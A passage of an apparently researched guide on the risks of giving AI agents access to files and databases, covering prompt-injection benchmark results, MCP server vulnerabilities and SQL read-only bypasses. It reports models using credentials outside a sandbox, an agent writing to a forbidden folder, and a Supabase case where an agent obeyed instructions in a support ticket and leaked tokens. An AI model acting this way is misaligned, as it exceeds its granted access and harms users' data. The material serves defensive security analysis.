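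The best evidence on the other side comes from agents that use a web browser. VentureBeat describes a May 2026 test of Claude Opus 4.8 in which professional attackers had ten tries at each of 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. Without extra safeguards, 31.5% of the attempts succeeded. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded against its successor, Opus 5, across 129 scenarios.

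That is a remarkable improvement, but by the usual statistical rule, no successes in 129 independent scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. The two results also may not be comparable, because The Decoder's figure is for Anthropic's own software, which may have had safeguards switched on. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that browser attacks developed against Opus 4.7 still worked against newer models that had no additional safeguards.

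That statement comes from the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current Fable 5.2. A system card is a developer's report on how a model did in tests, and this one includes results from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several model developers. Gray Swan collected attacks from public competitions, kept 1,804 that worked well across different models, and ran them in 37 scenarios where success meant serious harm, such as leaking private data, destroying data or making an unintended payment. A single attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time. Most successes came when the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface.

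Other companies' models did much worse. According to Anthropic, attacks on the strongest rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded within 15 tries 9.2% of the time, and attacks on most others succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time. OpenAI's own figures look better. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of injections in outside content, meaning nearly 3% worked. That figure comes from a different test, so it can't be used to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's.

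Even success rates this low are useful to an attacker who can plant text where many agents will read it. At 0.1%, text that reaches 10,000 agents would mislead about ten of them, if the attack is as effective as those in the benchmark and the agents respond independently. But agents running the same model may well respond alike, in which case the text would mislead either very few of them or a great many.

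The scores also depend on which attacks the benchmark includes. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that in July 2026, attacks on Opus 5 in Gray Swan's benchmark had a 2.0% success rate within 15 tries. The September system card gives 4.8% for the same model, most likely because the later results cover nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks.

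A determined attacker would go further and write new attacks for the target. To imitate this, Gray Swan has an automated attacker called Shade, which learns from its failures. It trains on 40 coding scenarios and then gets 200 attempts at each of them. Anthropic reports these results for the newest and strongest version of Shade, with and without probes, which are programs that inspect the results of tool calls for planted instructions before the model acts on them:

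| Model (with extended thinking) | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken at least once, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken at least once, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The probes stopped more than three quarters of the attacks that had worked against Fable 5.1, but they hardly changed the number of scenarios the attacker could break. An attacker who can keep trying can still break almost every scenario. On the fixed benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1's coding scenarios had succeeded only 0.3% of the time within 15 tries.

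Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, which is partly fair. Real attackers don't usually know the exact set-up they are attacking, and repeated attempts make it more likely that someone notices. In the Fable 5.1 results, all the successful attacks went through the older Opus 4.8, which answers in Fable 5.1's place when a separate filter flags a request as a cybersecurity risk. This happened to about 64% of the requests in this test. No attacks worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

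Fable 5.1 may therefore be far more robust than the table suggests. But the filter decided which requests each model received, so Fable 5.1 might not have resisted the attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.8. Either way, users get both models together, so an attacker needs only the weaker one to fail.

Ordinary mistakes are harder to test for because they depend on what the user meant. Training helps if it makes the agent ask before acting. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but cautioned that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

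The second premise therefore still holds, but it is weaker than it would have been a year ago. Attacks copied from a public collection will nearly always fail against the best models. But no test has shown that an attack designed for a particular agent will fail, and a user would need that assurance before giving an agent dangerous access and trusting the model not to misuse it.

### Whether the limits hold

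The third premise is almost true by the definition of authority. In practice, people can be wrong about how much authority an agent has, because enforcement can have flaws and capable agents may find further credentials. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, while the older Mythos 5 did so in 39%.

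Any credential the agent can reach is already part of its authority, even if no one meant to grant it. Such cases are evidence that people underestimate an agent's authority, and the remedy is to find and remove stray credentials. An undiscovered flaw is harder to account for, because the worst realistic outcome assumes there isn't one. A user can prepare for such a flaw by setting limits in more than one layer. For example, if no login on the machine can delete the customer records, an agent that escapes its sandbox still can't delete them.

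The enforcement of permissions can have flaws too, but they are easier to fix for good than a model's vulnerability to injection. A programmer who corrects a faulty path check closes that hole for every later call, whoever makes it. But if a developer blocks a phrase that has misled a model, an attacker can rephrase it, and David C warns that there are unlimited ways to do this.

### Expected loss as a guide to decisions

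Someone could accept all three premises and still object to basing a decision on the worst outcome, because almost any useful agent has an alarming one. An agent that can send email could wreck its user's reputation. A human assistant could too, but people still hire assistants because they rarely do such harm. Expected loss accounts for how likely the harm is and can be weighed against the value of the work. The low share of irreversible actions in Anthropic's sample supports the objection, since it suggests that most of what agents do is fairly safe.

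The objection is right about an agent whose mistakes are frequent and cheap to correct. The firm in the worked example can count its misfiled invoices and decide whether the agent is worth £4,000 a year in corrections.

The probabilities are much less dependable when attackers are involved. Attackers put more effort into more valuable targets, so the chance of a harm can rise with its size. The gap between the fixed benchmark and the Shade results suggests how much the success rate can depend on effort, although the two used different scenarios. An average is also a poor guide for a firm that couldn't survive the worst case. If the firm in the example has reserves of £500,000, losing £1 million would close it, however many years had passed without a deletion.

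The worst outcome also limits the expected loss. Let q be the probability that a task causes any harm, W the cost of the worst harm one task could do, and E the expected loss per task. Since no harm costs more than W, E can't be greater than q × W. In the example, q is about 1 in 50 and W is £1,000,000, so E is at most about £20,000 per task. This limit is very loose, since E is only £2.40 under the example's invented probabilities, but it holds however wrong the estimate for the rare deletion is. Taking the backups out of the agent's reach lowers the limit a hundredfold.

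The owner of a system can therefore use both measures, first removing any authority whose worst outcome would be unbearable, then using expected loss to choose among the remaining arrangements. The second step is necessary because narrower access often makes an agent less useful, and the owner can't judge from the worst outcome alone how much usefulness is worth giving up.

Agents that need broad access and also read text from strangers are the hardest to fit into this scheme. David C recommends a simple rule from a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from someone, it should have only the privileges that person would get. An agent would then have no privileged tools while it reads email from the public. David C suggests that a language model may not be suitable at all for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

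## Access to files

An agent can reach a user's files through an MCP server or through tools built into its host. The filesystem server, which the Model Context Protocol project publishes as an example for developers, shows what such a grant allows. Anthropic's *Filesystem* (2026), the page from which Claude's users install it, lists 14 tools for version 2026.7.4:

| Tools | Effect |
|---|---|
| `read_file`, `read_text_file`, `read_media_file`, `read_multiple_files` | Return the contents of text, image or audio files |
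| `list_directory`, `list_directory_with_sizes`, `directory_tree`, `search_files`, `get_file_info` | Return names, sizes, dates and similar details |
| `list_allowed_directories` | Returns the folders the server may use |
| `create_directory` | Creates a folder |
| `write_file`, `edit_file` | Create a file, overwrite it or change part of it |
| `move_file` | Moves or renames a file or folder |

An agent can destroy data even though none of these tools deletes files. `write_file` replaces the contents of an existing file, so an agent that summarizes a report and saves the summary under the report's filename erases the report. People may not notice the loss for some time, because the folder still contains a file with the right name.

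`edit_file` can preview a change before making it. The server's README, which Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server* reproduces, recommends always previewing first. But the preview is off by default and runs only if the model turns it on.

Moving a file can do damage even if it overwrites nothing. A website may stop working if an agent moves its settings file, and a document moved into a temporary folder may be deleted the next time another program empties that folder. `move_file` fails if the destination already exists, so it can't overwrite anything, and its developers label it non-destructive. A host that relies on the label might skip the approval prompt.

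### Allowed directories and Roots

The user lists one or more allowed directories in the server's configuration. Before each operation, the server's code checks that the path is inside one of them. A bug in this check can expose everything else the user can open.

Running the server in a container gives a firmer limit. A container is an isolated environment where a program can use only the folders the user has attached. The README shows how to attach a folder as read-only. `write_file` then stays on the tool list, but writes to that folder fail even if the server's own check has a bug.

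Hosts have also been able to set the allowed folders through Roots, a protocol feature that lets a host send a server a list of folders relevant to the current work. The README recommended this method. The host's list replaced the folders named when the server started, so a user who had allowed only the invoices folder could end up sharing a whole workspace.

The July 2026 revision of the protocol deprecated Roots, which means developers should stop building on it. Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) calls the feature "informational guidance" and notes that the protocol doesn't force servers to stay within the listed folders. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, gave this as one reason for dropping Roots, along with low adoption and clearer alternatives. Van Gent also expected a small gain in security, because a server could misuse what the list tells it about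 the user's folders. Roots still works for now, and Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, gives 28 July 2027 as the earliest date for its removal.

Under the specification, developers should instead pass folders through tool parameters, resource addresses or server configuration. These options differ greatly in how well they limit an agent. The model fills in tool parameters, so the server needs to check any folder passed that way against a fixed list. The server's configuration can hold that list, because the user writes it before the agent starts and the agent can't change it without write access to the configuration file.

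Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, a guide for Python developers, suggests taking file paths as ordinary tool arguments instead of using Roots. That works for telling a server where to look. But a developer who also relied on Roots to restrict the server has to add a restriction elsewhere, or the model, which supplies the arguments, will determine which paths the server can access.

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before its built-in file tools read or write outside its starting folder. Anthropic describes this boundary as a permission prompt, so a user who approves requests without reading them can lift it.

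### What reading exposes

Read-only access protects files from change, but Anthropic warns in its guide to deploying agents securely that read-only access to a folder of code can still expose credentials. Developers often keep passwords and keys next to the programs that use them. An earlier copy of the guide lists the usual places: `.env` files can hold database passwords and keys for online services, `.npmrc` and `.pypirc` can hold tokens for the registries where developers publish packages, and files ending in `.pem` or `.key` can hold private keys.

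The harm from one of these files can extend far beyond the project. For example, a thief with a token for publishing packages could send malicious code to everyone who installs the next version.

A home directory, the folder where a computer keeps one user's files and settings, can contain Git passwords in plain text and login details for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts. It also commonly contains the SSH keys a developer uses to log in to other machines, along with personal records such as tax returns, medical letters, photographs and saved messages. A user who gives an agent access to the whole home directory for help with one spreadsheet also gives it access to all of these files.

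The owner of a stolen key can cancel it but may not find out it was stolen, because reading a file normally leaves it unchanged.

Reading a secret doesn't disclose it to an attacker unless the contents can then leave. If planted text leads an agent to open the user's private key but the agent can't send anything out, it can only show the key to the user, who already has it. The key could reach other people if the agent has a second tool that can send data, or if it can save the key in a folder that the user shares. The key can also leave later if the agent copies it into a code project that the user then publishes.

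If the model runs in a data centre, the agent sends a file's contents to the company that runs the model as soon as it reads the file. Many users accept this for source code under a contract with the company, but they may not have considered that it also happens with private files, such as a spouse's medical letters.

Reading files also exposes the agent to text planted by an attacker. For example, a folder of downloaded code can contain secrets the attacker wants, along with a README whose instructions mislead the agent into looking for them.

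The simplest protection is to keep secrets out of the folder. Anthropic suggests copying only the source files the agent needs. This works even if the agent is compromised, although it is inconvenient when the program needs passwords to run.

### Why writing can amount to running code

A file tool can change instructions that other programs carry out, even though it can't start a program itself. On many systems, the shell runs the commands in a file called `.bashrc` when the user opens a terminal. An agent that can edit this file can choose commands that will run with all the user's rights, even if it has never had access to a terminal. The backup script in the earlier example worked the same way, but the danger was easier to see because the file was obviously a program.

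Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives a sense of how many such files there are. It lists "protected paths", which Claude Code treats more cautiously than other files. The list includes:

- start-up files for several shells
- the `.git` folder, which holds a project's history and can hold scripts that Git runs automatically
- settings for code editors and build tools
- settings for agents, including `.mcp.json`, which can name the MCP servers a host should start.

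The last entry matters because a local MCP server is a program that runs with the user's rights. If a host starts the servers listed in that file without the user's approval, an agent that can edit the file can add a program it chooses, and the host will run it.

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it writes to a protected path, even if the user has set a rule allowing such edits. In auto mode, a second model reviews the write. Anthropic says these checks are meant to prevent accidental damage to a project's history and to Claude's own settings. They also make deliberate misuse harder.

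A list of protected files can't include every file that could carry harmful code, because a coding agent has to be able to edit the source code of the program it is working on. If planted text leads the agent to add a harmful line, that line runs with the user's permissions when the user tests the project. Reviewing the changes first helps, but a reviewer can miss one bad line among hundreds, especially in a build script that nobody normally reads.

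Cutting off an agent's network access doesn't fully contain it. Anthropic warns that without limits on files, a compromised agent could tamper with other parts of the system to gain network access. For example, it could set up a program to start when the user next logs in. That program would run outside any sandbox around the agent and could send out whatever the agent had collected.

### How a folder boundary fails

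The discussion so far has assumed that the agent stays inside the folder it was given. It can get out through flaws like those found in two of the project's own reference servers. Each flaw has a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of software flaws.

In March 2025, Elad Beber, a researcher at the security company Cymulate, found two flaws in the filesystem server. Beber's *EscapeRoute* explains that the first, CVE-2025-53110, arose because the server checked whether a requested path began with the text of an allowed one. If the user had allowed `/home/ana/invoices`, the server would also accept the neighbouring folder `/home/ana/invoices-private`, and an agent could list, read and write files there. The usual fix for this kind of flaw is to compare whole folder names.

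This flaw exposes only folders with a suitable name, which many computers won't have. Another flaw, CVE-2025-53109, did not have that restriction. It involved symbolic links, which are entries in a folder that point to a file or folder elsewhere. If a link inside the invoices folder points to the system's password settings, a program that opens the link opens those settings.

The server's developers had anticipated this, so their code followed each link to its real destination and raised an error if the destination was outside the allowed directories. But the code that handled the error was written for cases where the agent is creating a new file. It checked the folder containing the link, found that this folder was allowed, and let the request through.

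Beber used this flaw to turn a file write into running code. A Mac can start a program automatically at login if a suitable settings file is in a certain folder. Beber had the server write such a file through a link, and the Calculator opened when the user next logged in. An attacker could use the same method to start a harmful program.

The attack needed a link, which the filesystem server has no tool to create. In Beber's demonstration, another user of the same machine created it. Downloaded projects can also contain links, so an attacker doesn't always need an account on the computer. The settings folder that Beber reached was inside the user's home directory, so an agent with write access to the whole home directory could change it without exploiting any flaw.

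During the test, Claude looked up its allowed directories and commented that it might have found a security vulnerability. By then it had already used the forbidden folder.

Anthropic fixed both flaws in version 2025.7.1, released on 1 July 2025, three months after Beber reported them. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) and OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) both give a severity of 7.3 out of 10.

A folder boundary can also fail because nobody realized that a tool gives access to files. Git stores versions of a project in a repository, normally a folder with the project's files and their history. The reference Git server lets an agent manage repositories with tools such as `git_add` and `git_diff_staged`, whose names suggest work on code rather than access to private files.

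The `git_init` tool in mcp-server-git turned a folder into a new repository. MITRE's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025) records that the tool accepted any folder the server's process could use (CVE-2025-68143). *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent could turn the folder containing the user's SSH keys into a repository, and the other Git tools would then treat the keys as project files and display their contents. Checking that those later calls stayed inside the repository wouldn't have helped, because the keys were now inside it.

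The developers fixed this by removing `git_init` in version 2025.9.25, because they had intended the server only for existing repositories. MITRE's record gives a severity of 6.5, and an assessment that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added in December 2025 lists no exploitation.

CVE-2026-27735 could be exploited in an existing repository. The `git_add` tool stages a file, meaning that Git stores a copy of its contents for the next saved version. The tool didn't check that the file was inside the repository, so it could stage a private key from elsewhere on the disk. A second call, to show the staged changes, would then return the key. A user asked to approve both calls might not realise that staging a file and then displaying changes would reveal a private key. The key could also leave the computer if someone later saved the staged changes and sent them to a shared copy of the project.

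The flaw arose because the server used a software library instead of the Git program. Git refuses to stage files from outside a repository, but the library didn't. Version 2026.1.14 fixed this by passing the request to the Git program, according to OSV's *GHSA-vjqx-cfc4-9h6v* (2026). The flaw has a severity of 6.4.

The four repairs protect only people who install them. On a computer with an old version, the worst realistic outcome of granting access still includes the damage the flaws allow.

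### How common such flaws are

Huang, Tang and colleagues used a program called MCP-FSD, which they described in October 2026, to investigate whether these flaws are isolated mistakes or a widespread problem. They call the problem filesystem capability laundering, because a tool with a harmless purpose gives access to unrelated files.

Their definition compares two sets. For a tool t, Reach(t) is every file read or write that an attacker could cause by influencing the tool's arguments. B(t, d) is every file read or write that the tool's name, description and input schema justify in a particular deployment d, which includes the folder the user chose. The tool launders filesystem capability if Reach(t) is not contained in B(t, d), that is, if an attacker can cause at least one read or write outside the tool's implied scope.

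The implied scope of `git_add` was the repository, but the tool could reach any file the server's process could read. A general file tool can have the same reach without meeting the definition if its user has deliberately allowed it to open any file. Whether a tool is faulty therefore depends on what its user was entitled to expect, and for many tools nobody has written that down.

#### From 21,097 servers to 150 confirmed cases

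The team catalogued 21,097 servers from nine registries. They selected 7,222 local, open-source servers to install and run, and could sort the tools by function for 4,806 of them. They did the sorting with a language model that read the tools' descriptions.

Of the 4,806 triaged servers, 2,131 appeared to have some ability to work with files. The model had labelled most of these "FileSystem", but 787 of them, or 16.4% of all triaged servers, lacked that label. Someone who looked only at servers with the label would miss 37% of those that appeared to have file access.

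Huang and colleagues treat the 787 as a first screening signal, and it is not a count of vulnerable servers. A server that remembers notes between conversations, for example, has to save them somewhere to do its job. The researchers also had no independent labels to check the model's sorting against.

A language model then searched the source code for missing or faulty path checks. It returned results for 4,292 servers and flagged 2,818 of them, with 10,304 findings in total. Faulty checks made up 61.6% of the findings and missing checks 36.4%. These are also only suspected flaws, and one careless developer can account for many of them, since the top 5% of flagged projects produced 18.7% of the findings.

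For selected candidates, MCP-FSD went further and tested the server itself. It estimated the tool's implied scope from its description, inputs, start-up settings and code, then placed a fake credential outside that scope. Each candidate had to pass three cases:

| Input | Sandbox | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile: aimed at the fake credential | Off | The server returns the credential |
| Harmless: aimed at a permitted file | On | The tool works normally |
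| Hostile: the same as before | On | The server doesn't return the credential |

The first case shows that the flaw is real. The second checks that the tool still works in the sandbox, because a sandbox that broke the tool would also block the attack. The third tests whether the sandbox stops the attack.

The team confirmed 150 instances, each a combination of a tool and a sandbox policy. In 136, the exact text of the fake credential appeared in the server's response in the first case but not in the third. The team confirmed the other 14 with different evidence, such as a change to a file. Nearly all of the tools were easy to exploit, since a plain file path was enough in 144 instances. The other six required a path hidden inside a properly formatted document.

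Only 38 of the 150 confirmed instances involved getting past an existing check, and the other 112 apparently had no check. In the source-code search, by contrast, faulty checks were more common than missing ones. If the confirmed instances are typical, developers could prevent most of these flaws with a basic path check. Huang and colleagues suggest building one into the developer kits, and note that the official TypeScript kit doesn't have one.

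#### What the sandbox result is worth

The sandbox stopped the hostile request in all 150 confirmed instances, but an instance was confirmed only if it passed all three cases. Any flaw the sandbox failed to stop, or any tool it broke, would have dropped out of the count. The result therefore can't support the conclusion by Huang and colleagues that operating-system isolation reliably enforces the limits without disrupting normal use. The paper doesn't give the number of candidates that failed for these reasons.

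The result shows that for 150 real flaws there was a policy that blocked the attack and let a normal request through. For example, the old version of `git_add` returned the fake credential when it was tested without the sandbox. With the sandbox, which needed no information about the faulty library, the tool could still stage a permitted file, but the operating system refused to let it open the credential.

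The study's results also may not apply to MCP servers in general. Of the servers that reached testing, 97% used Python or Node (a system for running JavaScript), and one registry, PulseMCP, supplied 84% of the servers that started. The study left out commercial and remote servers. It also didn't measure how accurately MCP-FSD infers a tool's scope. If MCP-FSD draws the scope too narrowly, it treats legitimate access as a flaw.

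MCP-FSD assumes that the agent makes the tool call, so the 150 instances show that the servers would carry out a harmful request, but not how often an attacker could get an agent to send one. This gap doesn't matter if the agent is compromised, because the attacker then chooses the calls.

The study probably also misses some dangers. It mainly tested whether servers would disclose files, and didn't systematically test for unauthorised changes. In a separate test, a server called mcp-architect wrote a file outside its storage folder until the sandbox blocked it. The team also didn't search for combinations in which one tool writes a file that another later reads.

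Besides path checks, Huang and colleagues propose that each tool declare which files it needs to read and write. The host could show this declaration to the user and then have the operating system enforce it. The idea resembles tool annotations, but a false declaration would be less useful to a malicious developer, because a tool that claimed to need only the invoices folder could access nothing else.

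### The worst outcome of three file grants

A user who wants help with a project usually has to choose between letting the agent read the folder, letting it change the folder, and giving it the whole home directory. The largest increase in risk often comes from letting the agent change the folder rather than only read it, because the project's code runs with the user's rights when the user tests it. Running the tests in a sandbox without access to the home directory would make this increase much smaller. The table assumes that the user doesn't use such a sandbox and that the agent has no other permissions.

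| Grant | What it allows | Worst if mistaken | Worst if misled | Worst if compromised | What can be recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project folder | Opening every file in it, including any passwords and keys | The agent misreads the code and the user acts on bad advice | The agent tells the user that a malicious program is safe to run | The attacker copies the code and uses any keys stored with it | The user can cancel the keys, but copied code stays copied |
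| Read and write a project folder | Also changing source code, build scripts and the local version history | The agent overwrites unsaved work and damages the history | The agent adds code that steals or wipes the user's other files when the user runs the project | The attacker adds the same code without having to get past the model, and copies the project | Files with a copy on another machine, but nothing disclosed |
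| Read and write a home directory | Opening and changing the user's documents, keys, settings and start-up files | The agent overwrites years of documents and photographs | The agent changes a start-up file, and the attacker's program sends out the user's files at the next login | The attacker copies everything, enters the user's other accounts and keeps a program running after the agent has stopped | Accounts, and files backed up where the user's login can't change them, but no private records that have leaked |

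## Access to databases

Most organisations keep their customer records, orders and payments in a database, where one short command can read or change millions of entries. An agent usually reaches a database through an MCP server with a tool that runs any query written in SQL, the standard language for reading and changing records in tables. The server logs in with a name and password from its configuration, so the database applies that login's permissions to every query, no matter who made the request to the agent.

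According to Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025), Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, let an agent list the tables, inspect their structure and run queries. If a shop manager asks how many orders shipped late last month, the model looks up the column names, writes a query that counts the late orders, and puts it in a tool call.

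This design is convenient because nobody has to predict the manager's questions. But the tool list then barely limits what the agent can do, because the same tool can count the orders or delete them.

Microsoft (2026) takes a narrower approach with its SQL MCP Server. A developer lists the tables, views and stored procedures (operations saved in the database) that agents may use, and can hide fields from particular roles. The agent can't query anything the developer left out. This is safer, but it means more work whenever someone has a new kind of question.

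Some hosts add their own permission settings, which can be broad. JetBrains' *AI Tools* describes four settings in the company's code editors that let agents, without confirmation, read data, modify data, read a database's structure or modify that structure. Each setting applies to all databases, so a developer who allows changes to a test database also allows them to the live one if the editor is connected to both.

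### Roles, superusers and row-level security

In PostgreSQL, a login's permissions depend on its role. Crunchy Data's *Role Attributes*, a copy of the official manual, explains that a role with the right to log in is the same as a database user. An administrator can allow a role to read one table, add rows to another and delete from neither. The administrator can also give the role a view, which is a saved query that behaves like a table, instead of access to the tables themselves. A view of the shop's orders might show the order and delivery dates but leave out customers' names.

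Row-level security limits which rows of a table each role can see or change. The table's owner writes the rules, and PostgreSQL applies them to every query. The shop can use such a rule to show customers only their own orders, even if a query would otherwise return everyone's.

According to PostgreSQL's manual, row-level security never applies to superusers or to roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute, and it doesn't normally apply to the table's owner. If a developer gives an agent the login that created the tables, row-level security can be switched on and still not restrict the agent.

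A PostgreSQL superuser bypasses every permission check except the right to log in. Other roles can also do more than their access to tables suggests. Some built-in roles can read files on the server's disk or run programs there. The built-in role for reading all data is still subject to row-level security.

### One agent under four logins

Suppose the shop's agent only answers questions about late orders. It could give the same answers under any of four logins, so the manager can't tell from its work how much else its login allows it to do.

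The most restricted login can read only two views, one with order and delivery dates and one with stock levels. With this login, the agent can't retrieve a customer's address, however it words the query. But if a developer adds delivery notes to the first view, the agent can read whatever customers have typed there, including phone numbers and door codes.

An agent with a read-only login can read every table. It can work out which customers complained about late orders, but it can also read home addresses, staff records and any tokens that the shop's software keeps in the database. It can't change any of this data, but a badly written query over millions of rows can still slow the database for everyone.

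With a read-write login, the agent can also add, change and delete records, so a small mistake can do serious damage. A command to cancel one order needs a condition that identifies that order. If the model leaves out the condition, the database cancels every order. PostgreSQL largely reserves the right to remove a table for the table's owner, so the agent may be unable to remove the orders table, but deleting every row has much the same effect.

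A superuser login removes the remaining limits, so the agent can switch off row-level security and create new logins. If the shop manages its own database server, the agent can also run programs on that computer, much as it could with a terminal.

### Two meanings of "read-only"

A database tool's "read-only mode" can mean that the login has no permission to change data, so the database rejects any attempt. It can also mean that the login has permission, but the MCP server's code tries to filter out queries that would change data. Users see no difference until such a query gets past the filter.

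Before each query, Anthropic's reference server started a read-only transaction in PostgreSQL. A transaction is a group of commands that the database handles as a unit. In a read-only transaction, the database refuses certain commands, such as those that delete tables. PostgreSQL's documentation page *SET TRANSACTION* calls this "a high-level notion of read-only" because it doesn't prevent all writes to disk. A more serious weakness is that a query can include a command that ends the transaction, which also ends the restriction.

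Datadog's researchers found that the server passed the model's text to a software library that accepts several commands at once, so a query could close the transaction and then run another command with the login's full rights. In the researchers' demonstration, that command deleted every table. The attacker could be an ordinary customer who asks a company's chatbot to run a query exactly as written.

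The flaw was in the server's first release, in November 2024, and another researcher reported it eight days later. Anthropic corrected the source code on 29 May 2025 and archived the project the same day. But the downloadable package still had the flaw when Datadog published its findings that August. Users were downloading the package about 21,000 times a week and a ready-made container about 1,000 times. Even allowing for automated builds, people were clearly still using the archived project. Zed Industries, which makes a code editor, had released a repaired copy in April. The repair sends each query as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL limits to one command.

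### Filters that check the text of a query

Some servers inspect the query itself, often carelessly. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* attributes the failure of read-only mode in the package `@executeautomation/database-server` to a check that only tested whether the query began with `SELECT`, the SQL command for reading. Further commands could follow in the same query. NVD's *CVE-2025-59333 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists denial of service among the possible effects.

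Akamai, an internet security company, found an equally shallow check in an MCP server for the database Apache Pinot. The server also accepted calls from anyone who could reach it over the network, so an attacker didn't need to mislead an agent first. The company StarTree has since added an optional login, but the shallow check is still in the code.

Other servers search queries for forbidden words. This is hard to do well because the list has to include every SQL command and function that can change something. In ProxySQL, a program that relays queries to databases, a tool called `run_sql_readonly` combined a weak list with a connection that accepted several commands at once. Sawicki reports in *CVE-2026-48774* that a write could therefore follow a harmless read. Version 4.0.9 fixes this.

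Amazon Web Services (AWS) disclosed two flaws in its PostgreSQL server within a week of each other in September 2026. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) describes the first, an incomplete list of forbidden inputs that let an attacker change data in read-only mode. The attacker could do this without a login by placing SQL in something that a legitimate user's agent would process. According to HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, the list omitted a function that changes database settings.

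The other flaw was worse because planted text could lead to an attacker running operating-system commands on the computer behind the database. PostgreSQL has a command that can pass data to a program on that computer, and AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) explains that the filter could let this command through in the default read-only mode. The flaw affected only databases that customers managed themselves, and only if the agent's login was a superuser or had the specific right to run programs.

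Version 1.1.7 of the server fixes both flaws. HOL dates its release to 25 June, more than two months before the bulletins. People who updated promptly were safe by September, but those who hadn't updated were not told why they should until then.

The same kinds of mistake recur across a larger set of servers. Vivek (2026), in *MCP Servers for SQL*, describes a July 2026 series by Maximilian Hildebrand, an independent security tester, who found ways around read-only mode in 14 SQL servers, including the official one for the MariaDB database. Some had gaps in their lists of forbidden words. Others missed a second command or a write nested inside a read, or pasted the tool's arguments directly into SQL. On PostgreSQL, at least one attack ended with code running on the database's host. Vivek, whose company sells dashboards for SQL databases, misdates the Datadog study by eight months and doesn't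 report how many servers Hildebrand tested. The series is still good evidence that developers keep making these mistakes, but Vivek's account doesn't give a failure rate.

### Restricting the login itself

AWS recommends connecting the server through a dedicated role with only the privileges it needs, so that "the database itself enforces the boundary regardless of what SQL reaches it". To read data, the role needs permission to connect, use the relevant schemas (groups of tables) and read their tables. If the agent has to write, the administrator should allow only the kinds of change it needs to make, and only in the tables it needs to change. AWS warns against connecting as a superuser, which can also read stored database credentials and end other users' sessions.

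Such a role would have prevented the worst results of these flaws. In Datadog's demonstration, the query could delete every table only because the login had permission to delete them. The AWS flaw that gave access to the operating system doesn't work through a role that can't run programs.

A narrow role doesn't prevent every problem. Datadog points out that the reference server reused its database connections, so one caller could set a one-millisecond time limit and make other people's queries fail without changing any record. Closing the connection after each call prevents this.

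A read-only role may also be able to call a function that runs with its owner's rights. If the function deletes old orders, the role has the authority to delete them, even though it has no permission to delete anything from the table. AWS also advises making the role's transactions read-only, which helps, but a session can normally turn that setting off. The administrator should therefore check which functions the role can call.

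A filter is still useful as a second barrier, and AWS recommends having both a filter and a read-only role. Relying on the filter alone is tempting because it saves the work of setting up a role. Forkast describes the restricted mode of another server, Postgres MCP Pro, as a way to make agents safe without a separate read-only role. In September 2026 that mode also turned out to have a bypass, which affected every version up to 0.3.0. A fix was still under review when Forkast reported the bypass.

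### What an agent can disclose without writing

Even a perfectly enforced read-only role only prevents the agent from changing data. Any record the agent is allowed to read may enter the model's context, and from there it can end up in an answer, a log or a call to another tool. If the shop's agent talks to customers, one of them might persuade it to reveal somebody else's order.

Limiting the number of rows a query can return helps only a little, because an agent can still copy a table over several queries. According to the security company UpGuard, DBHub, an MCP server that works with five database systems, has a row limit, a time limit and a read-only mode. UpGuard still considers it more likely to expose data than servers that only wrap services already open to the public.

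In mid-2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated how private records could reach an attacker. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes the set-up. An imaginary company used Supabase, a platform built on PostgreSQL, to store its customers' support messages in one table and its private tokens for other services in another.

An attacker filed a support ticket containing instructions for a coding agent. A developer then asked the agent, running in Cursor, to list the latest tickets. The agent was connected to the database as `service_role`, a Supabase role exempt from row-level security. It followed the instructions in the ticket, read tokens from the database and added them to the ticket as a new message, where the attacker could see them. The database connection alone gave the agent access to private data, text written by a stranger and a way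 to send data back, which together are enough for a theft.

Willison notes that Supabase's documentation already recommended read-only mode, which would have stopped the agent from writing to the ticket but not from reading the tokens.

In September 2025, Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* replied that there had been no reported cases of customers losing data through MCP and that row-level security remained fully enforced. The demonstration contradicts neither statement. PostgreSQL applied its row-level security rules correctly, but they exempt the role the agent was using, so they did not protect the tokens. The lack of reported leaks is mildly reassuring, although a victim might never notice the theft.

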